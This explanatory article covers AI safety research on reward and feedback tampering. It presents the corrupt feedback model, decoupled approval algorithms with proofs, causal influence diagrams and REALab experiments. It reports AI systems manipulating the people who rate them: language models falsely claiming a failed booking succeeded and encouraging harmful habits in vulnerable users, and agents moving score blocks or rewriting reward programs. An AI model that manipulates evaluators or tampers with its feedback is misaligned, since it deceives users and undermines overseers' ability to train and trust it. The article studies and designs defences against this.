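# Decoupled approval and counterfactual feedback: training AI so that an action cannot influence its own evaluation

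## How an agent can influence the feedback that trains it

Decoupled approval and counterfactual feedback are designs from AI safety research for training an AI system so that an action cannot affect the feedback used to train the system on that action. Feedback here means any signal about behaviour that a developer uses for training, such as a reward, a rating or an approval score, and the evaluator is the person or program that produces it. Because the evaluator is part of the world in which the system acts, the system's actions can in principle change the evaluator, and training may then reinforce the actions that do so.

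*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an automated personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the user's rating. The assistant can raise it by being useful, but also by changing the user. If the assistant draws the user into addictive games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up, although the user might have objected at the outset. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a more direct possibility, in which the assistant turns the user into someone who simply gives high ratings. Both are cases of tampering, which means influencing the process that produces or carries feedback, so that the score received differs from the one the evaluator would otherwise have given.

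Language models have already learned to influence their own feedback in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small chat model, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating on hearing of it, and the model learned to report a successful booking or to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, a simulated therapy chat, only 2% of users would reward encouragement of a harmful habit. The model learned to identify those users and encourage the habit, while giving the rest sound advice. The researchers had written signs of gullibility into the vulnerable users' descriptions,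 so the result does not estimate how often this would happen with real people. It does show that fairly ordinary training can teach a model to manipulate users when doing so earns better ratings. Personalised systems may give models more ways to influence their feedback. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for fitting models to individual users, acknowledges the risk that users' preferences could gradually shift in commercially or politically valuable directions.

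### The corrupt feedback model

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train a system on scores. The system, called the agent, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to make high-reward actions more likely. Because an action can affect later rewards, training usually aims to maximise the sum of all future rewards, with a reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives myopic optimisation, which trains each action only on its immediate reward.

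The underlying mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of sets of states $S$ and actions $A$, a distribution $p$ over starting states, transition probabilities $f$, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In an MDP, the agent always receives the reward exactly as $r$ defines it, which Kumar and colleagues call the secure feedback assumption. This assumption holds well enough for most simulated games, where the reward channel lies outside the simulated world, but it can fail even there. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, which a capable agent could use to set its own score.

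Kumar and colleagues drop the assumption by defining the corrupt feedback MDP. It keeps the MDP as a description of the world and the task, and adds a set $K$ of queries the agent can send to the evaluator, a set $D$ of possible feedback, and a corruption function $c$. One time step runs as follows.

1. In state $S_t$ the agent takes an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$, for instance "how good would this action be?"
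2. The evaluator's true feedback is $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$, where $\delta$ is a feedback function that the agent's designer chooses.
3. The environment moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$, which depends on the action $A_t$.
4. The learning algorithm receives the observed feedback $\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$.

Corruption is the difference between $\tilde{D}_{t+1}$ and $D_{t+1}$. True feedback depends on the state before the action, but corruption depends on the state after it, so the action can influence its own score. For the personal assistant, the state includes the user's mind, and $c$ represents the gap between what the user reports and what they would have wanted before any manipulation.

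Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the query is the action itself and the feedback function is the reward, so the algorithm learns from $c(S_{t+1}, A_t, r(S_t, A_t))$. Suppose an honest reply deserves 3 points and a flattering one 2, but flattery puts the user in a mood that adds 2 points to any rating. The algorithm then receives 3 for honesty and 4 for flattery, so it will teach the assistant to flatter even if it works correctly.

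The model separates true reward from feedback, which ordinary reinforcement learning calls by one name. The true reward $r$ defines the task and is used to judge the finished agent, and no action can alter it. The algorithm learns from feedback, which has to pass through the world to reach it. If a designer programs $r$ into a computer and trains on the output, that output is feedback, and the agent may be able to influence it. A rising training score is therefore weak evidence of good work. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and finds small changes to the program that computes net profit. Much of what the firm owns is hard to value, so the owners could expose the error only by selling everything, at great expense, and they may lose a lot of money before they notice.

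### Ability and incentive

Whether a system tampers with its feedback depends on whether it can and whether its training rewards tampering. A learning algorithm has a tampering incentive if it tends to reinforce tampering, even if the agent cannot yet tamper. The term describes the training procedure and does not imply that the agent is scheming.

An agent's ability to influence its feedback depends on the agent and its surroundings. Kumar and colleagues point to two factors. The first is the size of the agent's actions. When a single action is an instruction to a subordinate program, it can start a long sequence that ends up affecting the feedback mechanism. The second is the overlap between the task and the evaluation. An agent that moves objects can often do its work without affecting its supervisor, whereas an assistant has to talk to the person who rates it. Engineers can reduce the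 agent's ability to tamper by isolating the machines that compute the scores, which may be enough for many present systems. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, which is their main reason for working on incentives instead. If training gives no advantage to tampering, extra capability does not create one, at least while the design's assumptions hold.

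A clean test record can mislead, because an agent that has never tampered with its feedback may only have lacked the means, and an agent with no incentive to tamper may still disturb its feedback by accident while it explores. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction in experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, measuring how effectively a model manipulates separately from its propensity to try. Unlike that propensity, which is a property of the finished model, a tampering incentive is a property of the training process that produced it.

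### Why every guarantee needs an assumption about corruption

In general, even a very clever algorithm cannot recover the true reward from corrupted observations. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for an earlier version of the model. In that version, the reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the state, and a corruption function turns each state's true reward into an observed one. Besides tampering, corruption there includes faulty sensors and badly chosen rewards, such as the score in a boat-racing game that an agent maximised by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while it lost every race.

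The theorem is about regret, which is the true reward that the best policy for an environment would collect minus the true reward that the agent's policy collects. It applies to an agent that knows nothing about the corruption, so every true reward function and every corruption function remains possible. For such an agent, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

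The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. If the original has true reward $R$, the mirror has true reward $1 - R$ and a corruption function that undoes the flip, so the agent observes the same rewards and behaves identically in both. Over $t$ steps, a policy that collects true reward $G$ in the original collects $t - G$ in the mirror. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least true reward that any policy can collect in the original. The policy's regret is then $M - G$ in the original and $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$ in the mirror. These add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more. Choosing the environment where $M - m$, the regret of the worst policy, is largest completes the proof.

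Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. A person can see that the shower reward is false, but the robot's data fit equally well with the shower reward being real and the reward for baking cakes being false. Any guarantee against tampering must therefore rest on an assumption about what form corruption can take, and that assumption is the first thing to check when judging a scheme. Uesato and colleagues, for example, assume in their proofs that tampering shifts the scores of all queries by the same amount.

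An agent can perform badly even when few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also considered easy environments, where the agent can reach every state and stay there, and where high true rewards are common. Even there, they constructed cases with just two corrupt states in which an agent that maximises observed reward does almost as badly as possible. With $n$ states that nobody has certified as safe, its average regret per step approaches $1 - 1/n$, or 0.99 for a hundred states. Even a Bayesian agent, which treats observed reward as evidence about true reward, can do equally badly when nothing in the data distinguishes the corrupt states from the others.

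### Learning about a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If being there corrupts the signal, the agent never gets another observation that contradicts the false report. Everitt and colleagues proposed decoupled reinforcement learning as a remedy. In their setup, an agent in state $s$ receives a report about the reward of a randomly chosen state $s'$, which may differ from $s$. The report is blank if $s'$ cannot be assessed from $s$.

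The smallest example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. If the reports from both states agree that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1, the agent can be certain of those values, because any others would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary agent would observe 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, with nothing to compare them with. It could rule out only the possibility that both observations are wrong, which leaves three of the four possible reward functions.

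In the general result, at most $q$ states are corrupt, and the agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if, for every state, it can get reports either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. A report from a safe state is correct by assumption. Among more than $2q$ reports, at most $q$ can be wrong, so a majority vote gives the right answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent gets a report on each state only from that state, so it meets the condition only when there is no corruption. A robot is much better placed to meet it if it can ask a person in the kitchen about the value of standing in the shower, or if it receives careful evaluations back in the laboratory.

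The bound in the proof is finite, but it grows exponentially with the time needed to cross the environment. A more serious limit is that the theorem suits faults that depend on where the agent is, such as a broken sensor. If an evaluator had the same bias everywhere, the biased feedback would win the majority vote. An assistant that permanently changes its user arguably creates a similar problem, because every later state contains the changed user. Uesato and colleagues also use decoupling, but only for queries about other actions in the current state.

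### Looking for the path from an action to its score

A causal influence diagram helps a designer find such routes before training begins. In this graph, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows mark causal influence, and dotted arrows into a square mark the information available to the agent when it decides. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that, in a diagram with one decision, the agent can have an incentive to control a variable $X$ as a means to its score only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the score. Without such a path, the agent cannot raise its score by changing $X$.

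One example is a recommender system that earns reward for clicks. The posts it shows affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate those opinions. For instance, it may earn more reward by making users more emotional if emotional users click more predictably. A proposed redesign rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but still gains by showing interesting posts. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked before being influenced. If the model is trained on data from people whom earlier posts have already influenced, the reward can again favor manipulation. One way to prevent this is to train the model on posts offered individually.

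For the assistant, the diagram contains the path $A_t \to S_{t+1} \to \tilde{D}_{t+1}$, from the action through the changed user to the observed rating. In ordinary reinforcement learning the query is the action itself, so a second path runs from the action through the true feedback $D_{t+1}$ to the same rating. The assistant should learn from this second path. A good design removes the path through the user and keeps some way of finding out which actions are good. If the discount factor is above zero, there are also longer paths from the current action through the user's later state to later ratings, so several of the designs combine removing a path with myopic optimisation.

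Such diagrams remain in use. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering and the polarisation of recommender users among their applications. Everitt and colleagues stress that a missing path rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that one is possible, because the influence along it may be zero. The diagrams also do not show how strong an incentive is. Each missing arrow is an assumption about the world, so a dangerous system can look safe if the designer forgets an arrow. Even a recommender with no incentive to change users' opinions may change them as a side effect.

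A developer can prevent an action from influencing its own score in four ways. The evaluator can score a proposed action before the agent carries it out, so the action has not yet had any effect. The agent can carry out one action and learn only from the score of another, drawn separately from the same policy, as in decoupled approval. The developer can reward a question-answering system only on occasions when nobody reads its answer, an arrangement called a counterfactual oracle. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) includes a diagram of this arrangement. Finally, the developer can train only on data from before the system acted, although Kumar and colleagues caution that actions can influence their own scores again if training alternates with acting and collecting new data.

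## Training with decoupled approval

In decoupled approval, the agent carries out one action (the taken action) and learns only from the evaluator's score of another (the query action). Uesato and colleagues applied this to two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, policy gradients and Q-learning, and named the results DA-PG and DA-QL.

### Approval as feedback

The approach grew out of AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. In *Abstract approval-direction* (2015), Christiano describes an agent that picks the action $a$ with the highest $V(a)$, the extent to which the human operator would consider $a$ a good action on reflection. He contrasts this with an agent that maximises a utility function. An approval-directed agent cannot make better decisions than its overseer can recognise. In chess, for example, it would play the moves the overseer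 thinks are strong.

Uesato and colleagues use approval as a training signal. The query is an action, and the feedback function $\delta$ satisfies $\delta(s, a_1) > \delta(s, a_2)$ whenever the evaluator would rather have the agent take $a_1$ than $a_2$ in state $s$. A policy that maximises expected approval in every state is approval-optimal. Because approval already reflects an action's long-term effects, a designer can use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with approval in place of reward and a discount factor of 0. Earlier systems such as TAMER also learned from human approval.

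The evaluator then has to judge the long-term effects of each action. Uesato and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the environment well enough for the most approved action at each step to be the best one in the long run. Their theory only requires the evaluator to rank actions correctly, but the sizes of the scores matter in practice because a learner with limited capacity first corrects the errors that lose it the most approval. If the evaluator gives nearly equal scores when the choice hardly matters, training can focus on the choices that matter more. Ideally, the scores would also reflect what the agent, at its current stage of training, would do after the action. The evaluator would then have to change the scores as the agent learns, which people may find hard.

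### Why approval alone is not enough

An agent trained myopically on approval gains nothing by preparing to tamper later. But a single action can still raise its own score if the evaluator responds after the action has taken effect.

Suppose that the new state $s'$ adds an amount $c_{s'}$ to the score. An agent that asks about the action it has just taken receives $\delta(s,a) + c_{s'}$. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest true approval, and let $a'$ be a worse action that is more likely, by a probability $D$, to lead to a state that adds $L$ points. If no other state adds anything, the expected observed score of $a'$ exceeds that of $a^*$ by

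$$D L - [\delta(s,a^*) - \delta(s,a')].$$

This is positive when $L$ exceeds the gap in true approval divided by $D$. So an action that is one point worse but raises the chance of corruption by 10 percentage points will win if the corruption is worth more than 10 points.

Uesato and colleagues study this with an example in which the agent has two actions, a good one with true approval 1 and a bad one with true approval 0. The bad action leads to a state that adds 10 to any score the evaluator gives. An ordinary agent receives 1 for the good action and 10 for the bad one, so a correct learning algorithm teaches it to take the bad action.

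### The policy-gradient algorithm

A policy-gradient algorithm represents the policy $\pi_\theta$ by adjustable numbers $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that action $a$ becomes more likely in state $s$. The algorithm moves $\theta$ in this direction in proportion to the score, so high-scoring actions become more likely. One step of DA-PG runs as follows.

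1. Observe the current state $s$.
2. Draw a taken action $a$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$ and, independently, a query action $k$ from the same distribution.
3. Carry out $a$, which moves the environment to a new state $s'$.
4. Receive the observed approval of the query, $\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$.
5. Update the policy by $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

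DA-PG differs from ordinary policy gradients with approval feedback only in the second draw in step 2, so setting $k = a$ recovers the ordinary algorithm. A personal assistant trained with DA-PG would send one reply and ask the user how good a different reply would have been.

Unlike the decoupled reinforcement learning of Everitt and colleagues, DA-PG collects feedback only about the current state, so the evaluator's effort goes to situations the agent reaches. The evaluator can also take their time, which is impossible if a person has to score every proposal before the agent carries it out. But the evaluator has to judge an action whose results nobody will observe, and Uesato and colleagues expect this to be harder than judging what happened.

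### The additive assumption

The proofs rest on one assumption about corruption, which Uesato and colleagues call additive and query-independent:

$$c(s, k, d) = d + c_s.$$

The assumption is that each state $s$ adds a fixed offset $c_s$ to the true score $d$, whatever the query was. The taken action can affect the offset because it affects the next state, but the query cannot. A button that adds points to the agent's score fits this assumption, but a reply that persuades the user to rate that particular reply highly does not. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings.

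In the two-action example, the assumption gives these observed scores:

| | Query: good action | Query: bad action |
|---|---|---|
| **Taken: good action** | 1 | 0 |
| **Taken: bad action** | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary agent receives only the scores 1 and 10, because the query is always about the action it takes. With decoupling and a policy that chooses each action half the time, all four combinations of query and action are equally likely. The expected score is then 6 for a query about the good action and 5 for a query about the bad action, which preserves the true difference of 1. If the agent takes the bad action with probability $q$, the expected scores are $1 + 10q$ and $10q$, so tampering more often raises both by the same amount.

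### Why the offset drops out

Uesato and colleagues prove that, in any state and for any policy $\pi_\theta$, the expected DA-PG update equals the expected update of ordinary approval-based policy gradients in a world without corruption. Substituting the additive assumption into the update splits its expectation in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)].$$

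The first term on the right is the uncorrupted update, because the query has the same distribution as an action that an ordinary agent would take. In the second term, $s'$ depends on the taken action $a$, which the agent drew independently of $k$. The expectation of the product is therefore the product of the expectations, $\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$. The second factor is zero:

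$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

An offset that is the same for every query cancels out on average, because probabilities always add up to 1 and so cannot all increase. In the ordinary algorithm, $k$ and $a$ are the same action, so the offset depends on the query and the two expectations cannot be separated.

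The proof requires only that $a$ and $k$ be independent, so the taken action need not come from the policy under training. A developer could let a more cautious policy choose it, although the agent would then learn about the states that policy visits. The proof also holds for neural networks, since it does not require a separate parameter for each state.

Statisticians and machine learning researchers have used the same cancellation elsewhere. *Semiparametric Contextual Bandits* (2018) concerns learners that repeatedly observe a situation, choose an action and receive a reward. The reward includes a confounding term that can change arbitrarily between rounds, even if an adversary controls it, as long as it does not depend on the action chosen in that round. A learner can remove the term by choosing randomly, but a deterministic algorithm can incur losses that grow in proportion to time. *Action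 Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017) likewise estimates only the differences between the rewards of actions, which can stay learnable while their common baseline changes. DA-PG also learns from differences between queries, so an agent that always asks about the same action cannot tell approval from offset.

### Noise and its cost

The offset cancels only on average. Each individual update still contains it, and a learner needs many queries before the noise averages out.

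The two-action example shows how many queries are needed. Let a single number $\theta$ control the policy, with $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ as the probability of the good action. At an even policy, the gradient of the log-probability is $+\tfrac12$ for a query about the good action and $-\tfrac12$ for one about the bad action. Multiplying by the scores in the table gives four equally likely updates, $+0.5$, $0$, $+5.5$ and $-5$, before the learning rate. Their average is 0.25, the same as without corruption, but their standard deviation is about 3.7 instead of 0.25. If the policy stayed fixed, the expected sum of the updates would reach twice the sum's standard deviation after 4 queries without corruption and after about 880 with it. An ordinary agent's two possible updates are $+0.5$ and $-5$, which average $-2.25$, so more training tends to make the bad action more likely.

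Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score, from every score is a common way to reduce noise in policy gradients. It leaves the expected update unchanged for the same reason that the offset cancels out. In the example, subtracting the average of 5.5 lowers the standard deviation to 2.5 and the number of queries to 400. The remaining noise comes from the offset varying between steps, which subtracting a constant cannot remove. With such a baseline and an even policy, an offset of size $C$ and a true approval gap of $\Delta$ require about $4(C/\Delta)^2$ queries. An offset of 100 instead of 10 would raise the number to 40,000. If people answer the queries, this could make the method too expensive even while its guarantee still holds.

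In principle, a better baseline could depend on the taken action. This wouldn't bias the update, because the taken action is independent of the query. In the example, scores average 0.5 after the good action and 10.5 after the bad one. Subtracting the matching average makes every update exactly 0.25. This removes all the noise because the taken action completely determines the offset. Uesato and colleagues used a baseline predicted from the current state in their 3D experiments, where each agent trained for roughly 100 million steps on simulated approval.

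As well as adding noise, an offset can change which action an algorithm learns. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed that the choice of baseline can determine whether an algorithm learns the right action, even when two baselines produce the same variance. When most scores are positive, nearly every action the algorithm samples becomes more likely to be sampled again, so it may settle on one before it has tried the alternatives. They trained with natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the updates, on a problem with rewards 1 and 0. With a baseline of $-1$, which amounts to adding 1 to both rewards, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the worse action at three step sizes.

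Under decoupled approval, a large positive corruption can have the same effect by strongly reinforcing whichever query happens to accompany it. The danger depends on the algorithm, since Chung and colleagues proved a convergence result for ordinary policy gradients in the same two-action problem. For natural policy gradient, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the current policy's expected reward can ensure convergence to the best policy. That analysis assumes that each action has a fixed reward, but under decoupled approval a query's score varies with the action taken.

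### Two kinds of aligned incentive

To say what such an algorithm teaches an agent, Uesato and colleagues define two properties.

An algorithm has aligned convergence incentives if, with probability 1, its policies converge to an approval-optimal policy. This describes the end of training.

An algorithm has aligned update incentives if, in every state and at every training step, the expected update does not lower expected true approval in that state. Formally, $\bar R(\bar\theta_{t+1}) \ge \bar R(\theta_t)$, where $\bar R(\theta)$ is the expected true approval of a query drawn from $\pi_\theta$ in state $s$, and $\bar\theta_{t+1}$ is the expected value of the next parameters.

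For DA-PG, Uesato and colleagues prove aligned update incentives for one simple kind of policy, a mixture of two fixed policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. A single number $z$ sets the mixture, so that the agent follows $\pi_1$ with probability $\sigma(z)$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise. By the result above, the expected update is proportional to

$$\sigma'(z)\,[\bar R(\pi_1) - \bar R(\pi_2)].$$

The slope $\sigma'(z)$ is always positive, so the expected update moves $z$ towards whichever policy has the higher true approval. Expected approval keeps rising as $z$ moves that way, so even a large step cannot overshoot. In a policy with many parameters, however, a step in the right direction can be too long and lower expected approval. Ordinary policy gradients have the same weakness when there is no corruption.

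The result for convergence is similar. Under the usual conditions for policy gradients, the gradient of expected approval goes to zero, so training reaches a point where small changes no longer help, but that point may not be the best policy. DA-PG has aligned convergence incentives when expected approval is a concave function of the parameters, because then there are no lower peaks where training could stop. This condition rarely holds for neural networks.

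Later work has narrowed this gap for simple problems. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proved that, with a small enough constant learning rate, a basic policy-gradient algorithm finds the best action in a problem with a single repeated decision, even though expected reward there is not concave. Its shortfall in expected reward shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of steps. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves convergence for any constant learning rate, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. With myopic optimisation and separate parameters for each state, DA-PG faces a problem of this kind in every state. Neither theorem applies directly, because both assume that each action has a fixed average reward. In DA-PG, the average scores of all queries rise and fall together as the agent changes how often it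 tampers, although the differences between them stay fixed.

### The Q-learning algorithm

Q-learning keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,k)$ of the value of each action $k$ in each state $s$. Under approval feedback, $Q(s,k)$ estimates approval. The agent follows the $\varepsilon$-greedy rule: it chooses a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. In DA-QL, all estimates start at 0, and $M(s)$ counts the visits to state $s$. Each step runs as follows.

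1. Observe the current state $s$.
2. Form an $\varepsilon$-greedy policy $\pi_A$ for the taken action, with $\varepsilon = 1/M(s)$, and another, $\pi_K$, for the query, with $\varepsilon = \max(1/M(s),\, \alpha_{\text{init}}|A|)$. Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ is a small constant.
3. Draw $a$ from $\pi_A$ and, independently, $k$ from $\pi_K$.
4. Set the learning rate to $\alpha = \alpha_{\text{init}} / (M(s)\, \pi_K(k \mid s))$.
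5. Carry out $a$ and receive the observed approval $\tilde d$ of $k$.
6. Update $Q(s,k) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,k) + \alpha \tilde d$, and add 1 to the visit count of the new state.

As in DA-PG, the main change is to draw the query separately from the action taken. DA-QL also needs to divide the learning rate by the query's probability, so that rarer queries get larger updates. Uesato and colleagues call this the importance-sampling correction. The lower limit on $\varepsilon$ keeps the probability of every query at $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ or more, so the resulting rate never exceeds 1. It also means the agent never stops asking about actions that seem bad, even after it has almost stopped taking them.

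The correction makes the expected learning rate equal for all queries in a state. The agent asks about $k$ with probability $\pi_K(k \mid s)$ and then uses a learning rate proportional to $1/\pi_K(k \mid s)$, so the probability cancels and leaves $\beta = \alpha_{\text{init}}/M(s)$. The expected change in an estimate is

$$\beta\,(\delta(s,k) - Q(s,k)) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}].$$

The second part is the same for every $k$. So if the evaluator prefers $k_1$ to $k_2$ and the table's value for $k_1$ is not yet higher than its value for $k_2$, the expected update raises the value of $k_1$ relative to that of $k_2$. This is the Q-learning counterpart of aligned update incentives.

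DA-QL also has aligned convergence incentives. For any two actions $k$ and $k'$, Uesato and colleagues prove that the difference between the estimates converges with probability 1 to the difference in true approval:

$$Q_t(s,k) - Q_t(s,k') \;\to\; \delta(s,k) - \delta(s,k').$$

The estimates may all be off by the same amount, but the ranking of actions becomes correct, and the agent needs only the ranking to choose.

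The proof follows the standard convergence proof for Q-learning. Let $E_t$ be the error in the difference between the two estimates. At each visit to the state, this error changes according to

$$E_{t+1} = (1-\beta_t)\,E_t + \beta_t F_t,$$

where $F_t$ collects the random effects of the query and the offset. Given everything that has happened before, $F_t$ has an average of zero. The offset contributes nothing on average because it is independent of the query and because the expected learning rates of $k$ and $k'$ are equal. The lower limit on query probabilities keeps $F_t$ bounded. Finally, $\beta_t$ shrinks in proportion to one over the number of visits. The sum of these rates is infinite, so the initial error disappears, while the sum of their squares is finite, so the noise dies out. A general theorem on random processes then implies that $E_t$ converges to zero.

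This proof requires a finite number of states and actions, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and infinitely many visits to every state. It doesn't apply when a neural network replaces the table, because the network shares parameters across state-action pairs.

### How the policy can link a query to tampering

Without the importance-sampling correction, DA-QL can learn to tamper even though the query never influences the corruption. The reason is confounding, a correlation that arises from a common cause. Here the common cause is the policy, which influences both the query and the taken action. When the policy favours the bad action, the agent is more likely both to ask about it and to take it, so high scores caused by tampering tend to coincide with queries about that action.

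Suppose that in the two-action example the agent prefers the bad action during the first half of its training, both taking it and asking about it 90% of the time, and does the same with the good action during the second half. In the first half the offset averages 9, so the average scores are 10 for the good action and 9 for the bad one. In the second half the offset averages 1, and the scores are 2 and 1. The good action is one point ahead in both halves, but 90% of the queries about the bad action come from the first half, and 90% of those about the good action come from the second. Averaged over all its queries, the bad action scores $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 8.2$, while the good one scores $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$. Dividing by the probability of each query gives the two halves equal weight, which restores averages of 6 for the good action and 5 for the bad one.

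Uesato and colleagues observed a repeating cycle when they removed the correction. While the agent mostly takes the bad action, an occasional query about the good action usually returns a score of 11, so the good action's estimate slowly rises above the bad action's. The agent then switches to the good action, and the extra 10 points disappear. Nearly every query is now about the good action, so its estimate drops at once while the bad action's hardly changes. The bad action then has the higher estimate again, as it does for most of the training.

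DA-PG avoids this problem because its update already contains the correction. The gradient of a log-probability, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, equals $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ divided by $\pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, so rare queries automatically receive larger updates. A developer who trains on stored experience must record the probability each query had when the agent asked it, because the policy will have changed by the time the learner uses the data. The two draws must also be independent. A program that used the same random seed for both would always ask about the action it takes, and decoupling would fail without any visible error.

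The example also shows a limit of checking a design with a causal influence diagram. In a diagram of a single step, no path runs from the query to the corruption, and the evaluator uses the same feedback function with or without the correction. The algorithm still learns different behaviour with the correction than without it. Uesato and colleagues conclude that a designer has to analyse the learning algorithm as well, because the objective alone does not determine what the agent will learn.

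### Results in small simulated worlds

Uesato and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on the two-action example, starting from random estimates with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. They counted the runs in which the agent favoured the good action on more than 80% of steps.

| Algorithm | Runs favouring the good action over 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| DA-QL | 98% |
| DA-QL without the correction | 15% |
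| Q-learning with approval, no decoupling | 0% |
| DA-PG | 95% |
| Policy gradients with approval, no decoupling | 0% |

In the remaining 2% of runs, DA-QL still favoured the good action more than half the time. DA-PG failed from very unfavourable starting points, where the agent explored too little to discover the better action. In these runs, DA-PG also received a bonus for varying its choices, a common aid to exploration.

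The result for uncorrected DA-QL depends heavily on which action the agent favours at the start of training. If it favours the good action, it seldom tampers, so the correlation stays weak and the agent often learns the right behaviour. An ordinary agent lacks this protection because it receives the full reward for tampering every time it tries the bad action. Imperfect decoupling may therefore still help a system that rarely tampers at first, although the proofs no longer apply.

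A broader test used 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with 10 states and 4 actions, in which the corruption was larger in scale than the rewards. A separate agent, trained without corruption, supplied the approval scores. Uesato and colleagues counted a run as a success if the trained agent earned more than 80% of the true reward that this approver earned. DA-PG succeeded in every world, while policy gradients without decoupling succeeded in 35%. The agents trained without decoupling received higher observed approval on average, but lower true approval. Decoupling also reduced tampering on the main task in the 3D experiments.

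### What the evaluator has to know

Decoupled approval does not require an evaluator who can recognise tampering. Neither proof assumes that $\delta$ contains any information about the corruption function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, considers the demand on the evaluator fairly weak. If an assistant asks whether it should rewrite the file that stores its ratings, the evaluator only has to see that this would not help the user. The evaluator does not have to realise that it would corrupt the training, or penalise it. Methods that rely on detecting and punishing tampering fail when the agent finds a form that the detector misses. Decoupled approval by itself includes nothing to discourage tampering, but a developer can add a penalty for tampering that is detected.

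Shah's main objection concerns tampering that nobody can undo. In the 3D experiments, the reset after each episode erased the effects of the agents' tampering. Outside a simulation, an agent might rewrite its reward program while exploring. Decoupling would not specially reinforce that action, but the damage would already be done. Shah thinks the method is probably adequate when tampering causes harm only through the combined effect of many small acts. Present systems learn mainly from experience. Shah suggests that decoupling may be more useful for future systems that reason about their actions in advance, since removing the incentive to tamper might stop them from ever trying.

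The effect of a permanent change on training depends on its form. Adding 10 points to every later score would not prevent learning, because the change affects all queries equally and a baseline can remove it. If the change replaced every later score with the maximum, the scores would contain no information about approval, whatever the query.

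## Testing whether a trained agent tampers

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a 3D simulator, to study tampering in practice. Unlike ordinary simulated games, REALab has no secure reward channel. Uesato and colleagues then used it to test decoupled approval on agents controlled by neural networks.

### Scores stored in movable blocks

All feedback in REALab passes through registers, which are physical objects in the simulated world. The main type has two blocks, a base and an offset, and the distance between them along one axis represents a number. To send a score, the evaluator's program puts the offset block at the right distance. The simulated physics then runs for one step, and the learning algorithm reads the distance. An agent that pushes, carries or throws a block in the meantime changes its own score.

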